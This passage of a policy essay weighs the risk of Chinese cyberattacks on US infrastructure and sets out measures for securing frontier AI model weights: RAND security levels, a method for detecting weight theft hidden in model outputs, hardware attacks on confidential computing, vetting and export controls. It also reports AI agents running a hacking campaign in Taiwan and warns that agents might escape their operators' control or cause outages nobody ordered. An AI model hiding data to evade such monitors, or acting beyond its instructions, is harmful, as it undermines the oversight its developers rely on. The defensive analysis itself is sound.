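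Lloyd's wrote the scenario to test whether insurers could survive such a loss, and called it improbable but technologically possible. The figures are in 2015 prices and assume the attack damages generators, which take far longer to replace than a breaker takes to close. The attackers in Ukraine never damaged generators. If attackers only opened breakers across the same area and crews closed them within a day, the cost would be a small fraction of $243 billion.

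## Whether China would carry out such an attack

A state can have the means to cause a blackout and never use them. China has had nuclear weapons since 1964 and has never used one in war. Premise 4 therefore needs evidence of Beijing's intentions as well as its hackers' abilities.

### What officials think the access is for

In February 2024, US agencies and their partners in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand jointly warned about Volt Typhoon, the group that kept access to American utilities for years. The US agencies judged that the group was preparing to carry out disruptive attacks in a major crisis or conflict with the United States. Canada's cyber agency thought the direct threat to Canadian infrastructure was probably lower, but warned that an American outage could spread across the border.

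In their public Annual Threat Assessment for 2023, US intelligence agencies wrote that if Beijing feared an imminent major conflict, it "almost certainly would consider" attacking American infrastructure to slow US decisions, cause panic and interfere with the movement of troops. The 2024 edition dropped "almost certainly". "Consider" also implies little, since military planners consider many operations that their leaders reject. The 2025 edition, as MeriTalk quotes it, described a campaign to gain access "for attacks during crisis or conflict".

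ODNI released the latest Annual Threat Assessment in March 2026 (*DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, 2026). The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) argues that the assessment understates both cyber risks and China's strategy for Taiwan.

The choice of targets supports the official view. Volt Typhoon broke into networks on Guam, whose bases would matter in a war over Taiwan. Its break-in at a utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, fits less well, because the utility serves two small towns and has no obvious role in sending forces to the Pacific. The hackers may have wanted to cause panic, or they may have taken whatever access they could get.

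No Chinese order to prepare such attacks has become public. The nearest thing to an admission came at a 2024 meeting, where a Chinese official made indirect remarks about the intrusions, according to the Wall Street Journal. Most of the Americans present took the remarks as a tacit admission and a warning over Taiwan, but a former US official called them "somewhat ambiguous".

### Denials, counter-charges and Chen Yixin's warning

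China publicly denies the accusations. Its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center has called Volt Typhoon a disinformation campaign by US intelligence. When the 2025 assessment appeared, a Chinese embassy spokesman said Washington had long "hyped up" the China threat to preserve its military dominance, according to StratNews Global's *China Remains Top Military, Cyber Threat To U.S.*

Beijing accuses the United States of the same conduct. In April 2025 police in Harbin named three alleged NSA employees whom they accused of hacking the Asian Winter Games and infrastructure in the surrounding province. That October the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the National Time Service Center, which supplies the standard time used by Chinese power, transport and financial networks. Outsiders have not confirmed either accusation, but American spying on Chinese networks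 is well documented. Files leaked by Edward Snowden described NSA intrusions at Huawei, the telecoms company.

Chen Yixin extended this fear to AI in a September 2026 article in the journal of China's internet regulator. According to Martin, Chen listed six major AI risks, starting with threats to political security such as rumours and incitement. He called Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking and warned that some countries could now find flaws in bulk and link them into complete attacks. He did not allege that anyone had used either model against China, and did not discuss China's own hacking. Martin also mentions leaked documents that appear to describe a Chinese state-backed platform for rehearsing attacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure.

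Ben Buchanan's book *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) explains why rival states' fears of cyberattack reinforce each other. A state may break into a rival's networks only to get warning of an attack, but the rival can't easily tell this from preparation for an attack. Volt Typhoon's access could similarly be a deterrent, which Beijing would use only if the United States struck Chinese infrastructure first. But to an American utility, the intrusions would look much the same as preparation for a first strike.

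### Why Beijing might strike

An attack could help China without defeating the United States. American forces depend on civilian ports, railways, fuel and electricity, so a few days of confusion could give China time to land troops on Taiwan before help arrived. The political scientist Fiona Cunningham argues in *Strategic Substitution* (2022) that China developed cyberattacks, along with missiles and anti-satellite weapons, to put pressure on an opponent without threatening nuclear war. If she is right, attacks on infrastructure are part of Chinese strategy and not just something Chinese hackers are able to do.

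A cyberattack would work better early, before war looks likely and utilities disconnect equipment and check their networks. Hackers also lose access over time. If Chinese hackers lose 3% of their remaining footholds each month, they lose about 31% in a year (1 − 0.97¹²) and just over half in two years. A stolen model's advantage might last only four to seven months. Planners would therefore have a reason to use their access and the model soon, although troops, ships and weather would probably matter more to the date of an invasion.

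### Why it might hold back

In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), Joseph Nye names four things that can discourage a cyberattack: the threat of punishment, good defences, norms, and what he calls entanglement, where the attack would also hurt the attacker.

US retaliation could be severe. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review listed attacks on civilian infrastructure among the non-nuclear attacks that might lead the United States to consider using nuclear weapons. A nuclear response to a blackout is hard to believe, but Beijing could not be sure that the United States would respond only with cyberattacks. In survey experiments published in 2019, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found that Americans were less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack than for a conventional attack with the same effects. This might encourage an attacker, though people might be more willing to retaliate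 after a real attack had left them without water for a week.

An attack meant to keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan could also draw it in. An American president might hesitate to fight, and voters might support that hesitation, but blackouts at home could turn both in favor of war within a day. This seems the best argument against China striking before the United States has decided to fight.

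An attack would also put China's trade with the United States at risk. China sells goods to the United States and wants its chips, and the two governments have extended their trade truce until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. An attack would also reveal access that China's spies use, and the malware could spread beyond its targets, as Russia's NotPetya did. China would have to expect the United States to retaliate with models at least as capable as any China had stolen. Chen's article suggests that Chinese officials don't consider their own infrastructure safe from such models.

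### Peacetime, crisis and war

A large attack on American infrastructure seems very unlikely in peacetime. Erik Gartzke's *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) explains that the damage from a cyberattack is usually temporary, so an attacker gains little unless its armed forces can exploit the confusion. Beijing would be risking war for a disruption that engineers would soon repair.

Taiwan is the best test of Chinese restraint, since Beijing has a stronger motive there and Taiwan is less able to retaliate. If Beijing routinely used cyberattacks on infrastructure as a weapon, one would expect to see them in Taiwan. Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted 2.4 million attempted intrusions a day against government networks in 2024 and 2.63 million in 2025, though these figures include failed attempts and so measure activity better than danger. *Dark models* (2026), by Kang Lee of the Institute for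 Security and Technology, describes what China does there as espionage on an industrial scale, which does not require the hackers to switch anything off.

Whether China would attack during a crisis is harder to judge. Beijing might warn Washington by blacking out one city for an hour or by letting it discover an intrusion, but proving that it has access would also show defenders where to look. India offers a possible precedent. After deadly clashes on the Chinese border in 2020, the security company Recorded Future found signs of a China-linked group in organisations that run India's power grid. Officials in Maharashtra suspected that sabotage caused a blackout in Mumbai that October, but India's power minister blamed human error, and Recorded Future could not link the group to the blackout. The case is decent evidence that China prepares access during a dispute, but only weak evidence that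 it goes on to use that access.

A war between China and the United States would greatly weaken the main deterrents, because Beijing would have less trade to protect and would already be facing retaliation. Attacks on networks that serve military bases would then be likely. Attacks meant to cut off water to millions of civilians would be a further escalation that could provoke similar attacks on China and make a negotiated peace harder.

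Premise 4 requires only some plausible circumstance, and a war over Taiwan qualifies. The risk still depends on how likely that war is. For example, if there is a 10% chance of war over the next decade, and Beijing would attack civilian infrastructure widely in 60% of such wars, the chance of a wartime attack is 6%. That figure doesn't account for whether the attack would work.

### Whether AI changes the decision

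AI could make an attack harder to trace to its source. The expected cost of retaliation is roughly

a × r × C

where a is the chance that the victim identifies the attacker with confidence, r the chance that it then retaliates, and C the cost of that retaliation. If AI reduced a from 90% to 50%, the expected cost would fall by about 44%.

Lee argues that attacks using Chinese models are harder to trace and stop than attacks using Claude or GPT, because the Chinese developers don't report misuse. Two cases became public in August 2026. In one, the Taiwanese security company TeamT5 found that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attack volume after handing reconnaissance and malware development to DeepSeek and other open models. Lee thinks this case is more consequential than the other, the AI-run campaign in Taiwan that July, in which investigators could not identify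 the model. In that campaign, up to eight agents mapped 21 government systems in four days, took over at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records, then turned towards the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies.

The lack of misuse reports is a loss for defenders, since Anthropic's monitoring uncovered GTG-1002. But investigators can still use servers, stolen passwords, choice of targets and human sources to identify the attacker, even if they can't identify the model. TeamT5 was still able to link users of DeepSeek to the Chinese state. A large attack during an invasion of Taiwan would need little forensic work to attribute. Weaker attribution therefore matters most for small attacks in peacetime or early in a crisis, when Beijing could hope that Washington would doubt the evidence.

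The speed of AI could make a Chinese attack more or less likely. If agents can break into a utility in hours, Beijing has less need to keep risky access for years and can wait before deciding whether to attack. But if defenders use AI to remove intruders just as quickly, Chinese commanders may feel that they must attack before they lose access. Leaders on both sides would also have less time to work out whether a failure was an attack.

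The loss of human control is the most serious change because it could produce an attack nobody ordered. An agent sent to spy on a utility might crash a controller while exploring it. The utility might treat the outage as a fault in a calm period, but if ships were gathering near Taiwan, it could look like the start of a war. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, warns that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway". Chinese leaders who value tight control over their forces may also hesitate to use agents that could do more than they were told.

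### Sabotage and "Superintelligence Strategy"

China could also have a reason unrelated to Taiwan for attacking infrastructure. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) that no major power would let a rival build AI capable of dominating it. Each would threaten to sabotage the other's project, and the threat would stop both from racing for sole control. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think something like it already exists.

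*Superintelligence Strategy* describes how states could escalate against a rival's AI project. They would begin by spying on it, then use hackers or insiders to secretly sabotage its training runs. The next steps would be open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or on nearby power plants, followed by physical attacks on the data centre itself. The paper recommends that governments explain these steps to each other and build data centres away from cities.

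*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, 2025) objects that a state can count a rival's chips but may not detect a crucial breakthrough, so it could attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, RAND, 2025) disputes the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM could require a state to strike first at a country that had attacked nobody. Sabotage may also delay a developer by only a few weeks if it has backups elsewhere. A defender of MAIM could answer that a threat doesn't have to be certain to make a government cautious. That is true, but uncertain threats can also lead states into war by miscalculation.

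Theft complicates the scheme because it gives Beijing less reason to sabotage an American project. If an American developer is 12 months ahead but Chinese spies can copy each new model two months after it is finished, Beijing has less to fear from the American lead. Better security could restore the motive for sabotage, and it would also make the project harder to observe, which Arnold considers dangerous.

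The ability to steal a model probably makes early sabotage less attractive to China, but it does little to prevent sabotage in the final stage of a race, when Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the danger to be greatest. China has fewer advanced chips, so it could do less with the same weights. If the model were speeding up its developer's research, even a two-month lead might frighten Beijing. A spy who can copy a model may also be able to damage it, so Beijing could steal for as long as that was enough and turn to sabotage later.

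### The US–China dialogue

Washington and Beijing have started to discuss some of these dangers. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led a first AI dialogue in September 2026. After Trump and Xi met that month, the White House announced a continuing dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, according to *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (Khaleej Times, 2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the leaders signed no formal AI agreement.

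The hardest detail to settle is what counts as an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, then agree with the other on a threshold for sharing them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentary on the talks, Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天) also calls for reporting deadlines and consequences for failing to report.

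Such a channel could help if an agent escaped its operators' control and both governments wanted to prevent a war. It would do little about a deliberate attack, since the attacker could use it to lie.

After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Even if both sides keep to the agreement, an AI agent causing an outage while spying might not count as a major military operation.

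The US and Chinese governments scheduled their next AI dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Defence officials from the two countries also held two days of talks on crisis communication in Washington in early November, and naval and air officers met in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that progress on a separate memorandum about preventing accidents has been slow, partly because US officials disagree among themselves.

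## How AI developers could be secured

American developers can make their models harder to steal without anyone else's agreement. Talks with Beijing may make war less likely, but they won't stop an intelligence service from stealing a model. Most plans for securing models use the five security levels that RAND published in 2024, SL1 to SL5. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it and should withstand the class of attacker with the same number.

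| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Login with a second factor, regular updates, commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Weights only on servers, with encryption and a log of sensitive access; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Few copies under central management; interfaces that make copying difficult; approval by more than one person |
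| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data built into hardware, vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, software and hardware only from in-house or extremely reliable suppliers |

SL1 and SL2 mostly require precautions that any careful company takes, while the interfaces at SL3 are more specific to AI. A researcher often needs to question a model or measure its behaviour, but rarely needs to read the whole file of weights. The developer can therefore give staff a small program that runs the model but has no command for copying it. A spy who steals a researcher's password then gets the same limited access.

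At SL4, RAND recommends against relying on ordinary software at critical points, because states hold zero-days. An attacker who controls a server can switch off a software limit on outgoing data, but would find it harder to tamper with a separate device on the cable that enforces the limit. RAND also recommends two independent layers of protection at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker had a 30% chance of breaking each layer, the chance of breaking all of them would be 9% at SL3, 0.8% at SL4 and less than 0.01% at SL5. Real layers are rarely that independent, since one bribed administrator might be able to bypass several.

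RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. Its security levels are based on expert judgment rather than tests, and the experts disagreed about what the top levels need. Some thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen staff, which others thought unnecessary or unworkable.

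SL4 would still be worth having if SL5 could not be reached. Even a leading cyber power can run only a handful of top-priority operations a year, so if a developer could defeat ordinary operations, Beijing would have to give up another top-priority target to get the weights.

### Keeping techniques secret

For algorithmic secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define a matching scale, ISL1 to ISL5. The first two levels consist of good security habits that cost little. ISL3 adds formal document classification, a programme to detect insider threats and separate network segments. At ISL4 and ISL5, staff would work in isolated rooms shielded against electronic eavesdropping, go through government-style vetting and accept limits on travel and communication.

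The main principle from ISL2 upwards is compartmentalization, which means people learn only what their work requires. This reduces what one spy can learn, but also what colleagues can learn from each other. Suppose a developer divides 500 researchers into ten groups of 50 that may not discuss their methods with one another. A spy in one group learns about a tenth of the secrets, but the number of pairs of researchers who can talk freely also falls by about 90%, from 124,750 to 12,250.

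Protecting weights interferes less with daily work than protecting secrets, because researchers can use a model without having its file but must know a technique to use it. A developer can choose different security levels for the two, such as SL4 for weights and ISL2 for secrets, an example given by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. That combination seems sensible for a company worried mainly that an attacker could steal a hacking model and use it at once. It would not satisfy someone who, like Aschenbrenner, thinks the secrets matter more.

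### Limiting what leaves the building

A model's weights are much larger than its text answers, so a developer can limit outgoing data enough to slow theft of the weights while still letting answers through. The time a thief needs depends on the size of the weights, how much data may leave each day, and what share of that data can hide pieces of the weights. Anthropic announced early limits on outgoing data in May 2025.

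RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them very useful and almost free, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. Their effect depends largely on where the developer applies them. A research cluster that should send out only a few reports can have a very low limit, but a server that answers millions of customers needs a high one. If a service sends out a terabyte a day, a thief who could use all of that capacity could steal a one-terabyte model in a day.

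The developer can also reduce the share of the model's output that a thief can use, by checking whether answers contain hidden data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes how to do this even if the attacker fully controls the server that runs the model. For each token, the model calculates probabilities for the possible choices, and software picks one using a random number derived from a starting value, the seed. Rerunning the model with the same question and seed should therefore give almost the same answer, but an attacker who wants to hide data in the answer has to choose different tokens.

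The check works as follows:

1. A separate server logs every question, answer and seed.
2. A trusted verification server picks answers at random, so that the attacker can't predict which ones it will check.
3. It runs the question and answer through a clean copy of the model. Because it already has the whole answer, it can calculate the probabilities for every token in one pass, which is several times more efficient than writing the answer again.
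4. It flags tokens that the real model would have been very unlikely to choose with that seed.

Even answers that haven't been tampered with don't match exactly, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on what else they are processing. The attacker can hide data only where the check would accept more than one token. If it would accept any of k tokens at some position, the attacker can hide at most log₂(k) bits there. With no check and a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, the limit is 17 bits per token. In the experiments, rounding differences left more than one acceptable token at only about 2% of positions. If the check accepted two tokens at each of those positions, the attacker could hide an average of 0.02 bits per token, or about 0.1% of the limit without a check.

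Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. On the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check cut the data that an attacker could hide to less than 0.5%. That would slow a theft at least 200-fold, from the one day above to more than 200 days. The estimate counts every token that the check would accept, so it doesn't depend on guessing the attacker's method.

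However, the 200-day estimate holds only if the thief can't compress the weights. The compression that Brown and colleagues tested would shrink an 8-bit file about sevenfold and cut the theft to about a month. Rinberg and colleagues also acknowledge that a clever attacker might find prompts that leave more choices open. They assume that the attacker can't tamper with the logs or send data by another route, such as the timing of the answers.

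The false alarm rate is unclear because Rinberg and colleagues give it as 1% in their abstract and 0.01% in their list of results. Checking a million honest tokens could therefore produce 10,000 false alarms or 100. A security team could investigate 100 flagged tokens more easily than 10,000, although it would probably look for patterns across many answers in either case.

The method is promising against one difficult route for theft, in which the thief already controls a server that customers use, but it does not stop an employee from walking out with a disk.

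### Hardware that keeps the weights inside

A developer can encrypt weights in storage and during transfer, but an ordinary chip needs them unencrypted to run the model. Confidential computing protects them while the model runs. The processor reserves an area of memory that other programs, and even the machine's administrators, can't read. It also produces an attestation, a signed statement of what code it is running. The developer's key server checks the attestation and sends the key that decrypts the weights only if the code is the approved version.

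RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was a strategic next step for protecting weights, though it was not ready for everyday use in 2024. Researchers have since broken important parts of it. In *Battering RAM* (2025), a team led from KU Leuven in Belgium defeated protections on Intel and AMD processors with a device that cost about $50 and sat between the processor and its memory. *TEE.fail* (2025), by researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, described a similar attack on newer machines that cost under $1,000. The researchers extracted the keys that sign attestations and could then make an unprotected machine look safe, including one with Nvidia's AI chips. A key server that trusted the false attestation would send the attacker the key that decrypts the weights.

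Both attacks need physical access to a machine. Confidential computing therefore remains useful against remote hacking, the method used in most publicly known Chinese operations. It is much weaker against a bribed data centre technician or someone who tampers with servers during delivery, and a state could arrange either. Intel and AMD replied that their products were never meant to resist physical attacks. A developer that relies on these products still needs guards and equipment inspections.

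*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) proposes a stronger device called a secure weight module. Banks already keep cryptographic keys in sealed modules that use a key without ever releasing it. A secure weight module would similarly hold a model's weights and the chip that runs them in one sealed case, accept questions and return answers. It would have no operating system and no command for reading the weights, and it would erase them if someone tried to open it.

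No such module exists for frontier models. Gekker and colleagues cite industry estimates that making one resistant to state-level tampering would alone take 18 months to four years, and they think the complete device is probably several years away. It would do little to protect the weights during training, because the developer's software has to keep changing them, and it would not prevent distillation, because users would still receive the model's answers. But a working module would remove many of the places where one mistake exposes the whole model.

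### What developers have promised

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies, including their provisions for securing model weights. The table lists the commitments that five American developers made in their 2025 policies.

| Developer | Commitment | Attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A security standard called ASL-3, in use since May 2025 | Includes criminal groups and most insiders; excludes states that target Anthropic specifically and insiders with advanced access |
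| OpenAI | Stronger controls for models with "High" capability, such as strict access rules and outside audits | Names no class of attacker |
| Google DeepMind | Recommended RAND levels that depend on what the model can do | About SL2 for dangerous hacking ability; SL4 for a model that can automate AI research |
| Meta | For the most dangerous models, access for a few experts and protection as far as is feasible and commercially practical | Names no class of attacker |
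| xAI | Enough security to stop the theft of critical model information | "A motivated non-state actor" |

None of the five claimed that its protection could already withstand a state that made the theft a priority. Google DeepMind recommends SL2 for models with hacking ability, which is surprisingly low because SL2 does not cover even organised criminals. The company may think that losing a model useful to hackers is less dangerous than losing one that can do AI research by itself. That view is reasonable for the long-term race, but less so for the danger to power and water systems.

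These policies are voluntary, and the companies can change them. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI also planned to rewrite its safety rules.

Outsiders have little evidence of how secure the companies are. The Financial Times' anonymous sources put Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below SL3, and the newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier developers in general at about the same level. Neither estimate is an audit. Companies hire auditors to certify their ordinary security management, but those auditors don't test it by bribing staff or using zero-days. Gekker and colleagues write that no commercial testing firm can fully imitate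 a top-priority state operation.

The paper suggests that government teams test the developers' security by attacking their systems, continuously if possible. One model is the US nuclear regulator, which keeps at least two inspectors at every operating reactor. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security tests to AI companies, and the paper discloses that Irregular could profit from several of the recommendations. A government team's findings would be harder to dismiss as marketing, but the developer would have to let the team see some of its most valuable secrets.

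### The push for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a group at a think tank, is trying to prepare SL5, the highest security level, before developers need it. It wants American developers to be able to switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to, according to Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. They would have to build the parts that take longest in advance, even if they don't yet want the daily restrictions. Foresight Institute's *Lisa Thiergart*, a profile of one of the group's leaders, gives 2028 as the target for protection against state attacks.

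*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) set out a first set of requirements in May 2026. A June update contains 43 controls in ten groups and adapts a catalogue from NIST, the US standards agency. It concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff because a developer has to plan those years ahead.

The dates look optimistic. Gekker and colleagues expect SL5 to take more than five years, so a programme begun when they published in July 2026 would finish after July 2031. The Institute for Security and Technology itself thinks that, unless developers change course, SL5 will probably arrive too late, after AI has begun to automate AI research. If SL5 does arrive that late, a developer will have its most valuable model before it can protect it.

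*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for a national programme to speed this up. IFP, the think tank that published the essay, says the programme would cover hardware, software, people, facilities and security operations, with help from agencies such as the NSA and the Department of Energy. Sella Nevo, who wrote the essay, also led RAND's study of weight security and is a senior author of *AI Security Priorities*, so the three publications are not independent endorsements of SL5.

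Government help so far has been mostly advice. The NSA's AI Security Center and its foreign partners published guidance in 2024 on running AI systems securely. Gekker and colleagues want the center to tell developers more about how foreign spies target their staff. They also suggest that the Department of Energy, which already guards nuclear secrets, could provide secure sites for frontier models.

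Laws leave developers a lot of freedom in how they protect model weights. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights but doesn't set a minimum level of protection. Developers that sign the European Union's July 2025 code of practice agree to state which attackers they intend to stop, including at least outsiders who don't work for a state and insiders. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

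### What security costs

RAND's experts disagreed most about measures that would slow research and make it harder for staff to work together. As a rough calculation of when a slowdown is worth it, suppose a developer has a six-month lead, and security slows it by 10% while its Chinese rivals do not slow down. The developer loses about 1.2 months of its lead in a year. If a theft would wipe out the whole six months, the measures protect the lead only if they cut the yearly chance of such a theft by more than 20 percentage points (1.2/6). Measures that slow research by 1% need to cut the chance by only two points.

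This favours narrow interfaces, fewer copies and limits on outgoing data over moving every researcher into a sealed building. The calculation leaves out the harm a thief could do with the model. A larger slowdown is justified if a stolen model would cause blackouts, and a smaller one if GLM-5.3 is already good enough for Chinese hackers.

A company can't sell a model that is completely cut off from the outside world, so RAND exempts models in public use from SL5's isolated network. Developers also offer their models through partners' clouds, which adds more buildings and administrators to protect. Confidential computing can reduce how much a developer has to trust those partners, though *TEE.fail* exposed its limits.

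One compromise is to isolate the newest models until their release and protect the released ones less strictly. This fits the evidence that a thief gains most from a model that nobody else can use yet. Isolating the newest model is difficult in practice because developers want their engineers to use it every day.

Postponing SL5 is also risky, because a data centre designed without shielding, separate networks or room for inspections is expensive to rebuild. A developer that waits until the threat is obvious could buy software in a week, but a new building would take much longer. A developer that builds for SL5 now, however, could spend billions on a facility that turns out to be unnecessary. Given that uncertainty, the task force's plan to prepare now and impose the restrictions later is sensible, provided that the preparation is much cheaper than the full system.

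### Vetting without a new China Initiative

Gekker and colleagues propose that the government help AI companies look beyond the criminal records and past jobs that ordinary employers check. Government investigators already do this for people who handle state secrets. They examine finances, foreign contacts, travel, drug use, patterns of mental health treatment and social media, and they sometimes use lie detectors. The paper cites North Korean workers who got American technology jobs with stolen identities, and the Ding case, though a judge has since acquitted Ding of espionage.

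Such checks can easily turn into suspicion of people born in China. The US Justice Department started its China Initiative in 2018 to fight economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets. By December 2021, MIT Technology Review had counted 77 cases with 148 defendants, nearly 90% of them of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, and many of the cases against academics concerned undisclosed ties to China. Prosecutors had convicted about a quarter of the defendants, although some of the others were in China or still awaiting trial. In January 2022, prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, a year after his arrest.

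The department ended the initiative in February 2022. Its national security chief, Matthew Olsen, said he had found no biased decisions but accepted that the programme had created a harmful perception of bias. *Caught in the Crossfire*, a 2023 paper by Yu Xie and colleagues, surveyed about 1,300 researchers of Chinese descent, and 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers in the United States.

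American AI depends heavily on people who might feel the same. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had done their first degree in China, slightly more than had done it in the United States. If suspicion drives them to Chinese companies, China will gain their knowledge without having to steal it. The United States made this mistake with the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen, whom it held under partial house arrest on suspicion of communism. It let him leave in 1955 for China, where he led the country's missile programme.

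Supporters of vetting can reply that the risk is real whatever the Justice Department did, because Chinese security services can put pressure on an employee's parents in China. A check that ignored this would miss an obvious danger. Supporters can also base the checks on a person's access to the weights, not on ancestry, and give people a right to appeal. Gekker and colleagues suggest that some companies could use a few targeted checks instead of a full security clearance.

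A neutral rule about foreign contacts would still affect mainly immigrants, and most of the people it flagged would be innocent. Suppose two of a company's 2,000 employees are spies, and a check flags 80% of spies and 5% of everyone else. It would flag about 100 innocent people and, on average, fewer than two spies. If managers treated everyone flagged as a suspect, they would do a lot of harm and improve security only a little.

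Technical controls, such as requiring two people to approve every export of weights and using an interface that doesn't allow copying, reduce how much a company has to trust each person, wherever they were born. The company could then limit deep vetting to the few dozen people who can change those controls. These controls protect weights better than algorithmic secrets, which hundreds of researchers may need to know.

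### After a theft

A developer that detects a theft in progress may still be able to stop it by cutting the connection, even after the intruder has reached the weights, because a copy of half the layers is not a working model. Someone must have the authority to do this at any hour, even though it might also disconnect millions of customers. Gekker and colleagues recommend written plans that specify who makes the decision, and exercises that include model theft.

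RAND also includes honeypots at SL3. These are decoy systems or files that no employee has a reason to open, so anyone who does gives themselves away. They are cheap compared with a new data centre, and they can expose an insider whose ordinary work looks normal.

Once a thief has copied the whole model file, the developer can't recall it. Changing passwords and returning to a clean copy of the model may keep the thief away from the next version but will not affect the stolen one. The developer's most useful remaining task is to find out which model the thief has and warn the people it could be used against. They could then search for the flaws that the model can find, using the same model if the developer gives them access.

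Companies have reasons to keep quiet about breaches. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a hacker reportedly entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and took information about its technology. The New York Times reported more than a year later that OpenAI had told its staff and board but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no links to a foreign government. A company that has reasons to keep a breach quiet is badly placed to judge whether it threatens national security.

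The EU's code gives its signatories five days to report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights. California's SB 53 requires a report on stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. Under SB 53, a developer could therefore keep a theft by a spy agency secret as long as it hadn't led to any physical harm. Gekker and colleagues propose a shared centre, like those that banks and electricity companies have, where developers could report attacks in confidence. Lawmakers might first need to protect participants from lawsuits and competition law.

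The paper also recommends a national policy on how the United States would respond to a theft. The government would keep a detailed plan secret and publish a shorter warning, so that Beijing would expect consequences but could not calculate them exactly. Gekker and colleagues argue that American agencies can usually identify who carried out a major hack but find it harder to prove this in public. A warning can't deter much if most thefts go unnoticed. If victims discovered one theft in five and Washington punished half of those, a thief would face a 10% chance of punishment.

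Gekker and colleagues worry that such a warning could draw attention to how valuable the weights are and how poorly they are protected. The worry about their value seems out of date, since China's intelligence chief has already named the models that concern him.

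## Export controls, sanctions and criminal law

A developer can't recall a stolen model, but the US government can make the model harder to use. Running it takes chips, and the best AI chips are mostly American designs that Washington can stop companies from selling to China. Chip controls limit how many copies of the model the thief can run and the scale at which a Chinese developer can use stolen training techniques, but they don't stop a spy from copying the file.

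A chip shortage limits the use of stolen techniques much more than the use of stolen weights. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips for months, whereas one copy of a trained model with a trillion weights fits on about 18 chips. A shortage that delays China's next big training run by a year might barely slow a hacking team that already has the weights.

### What China may buy

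The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. In December 2025 President Trump decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip from an older generation. The next month the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, began reviewing applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which include independent testing in the United States, checks by the buyers on their own customers, and a cap on shipments to China at half the number sold to American customers. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remain banned.

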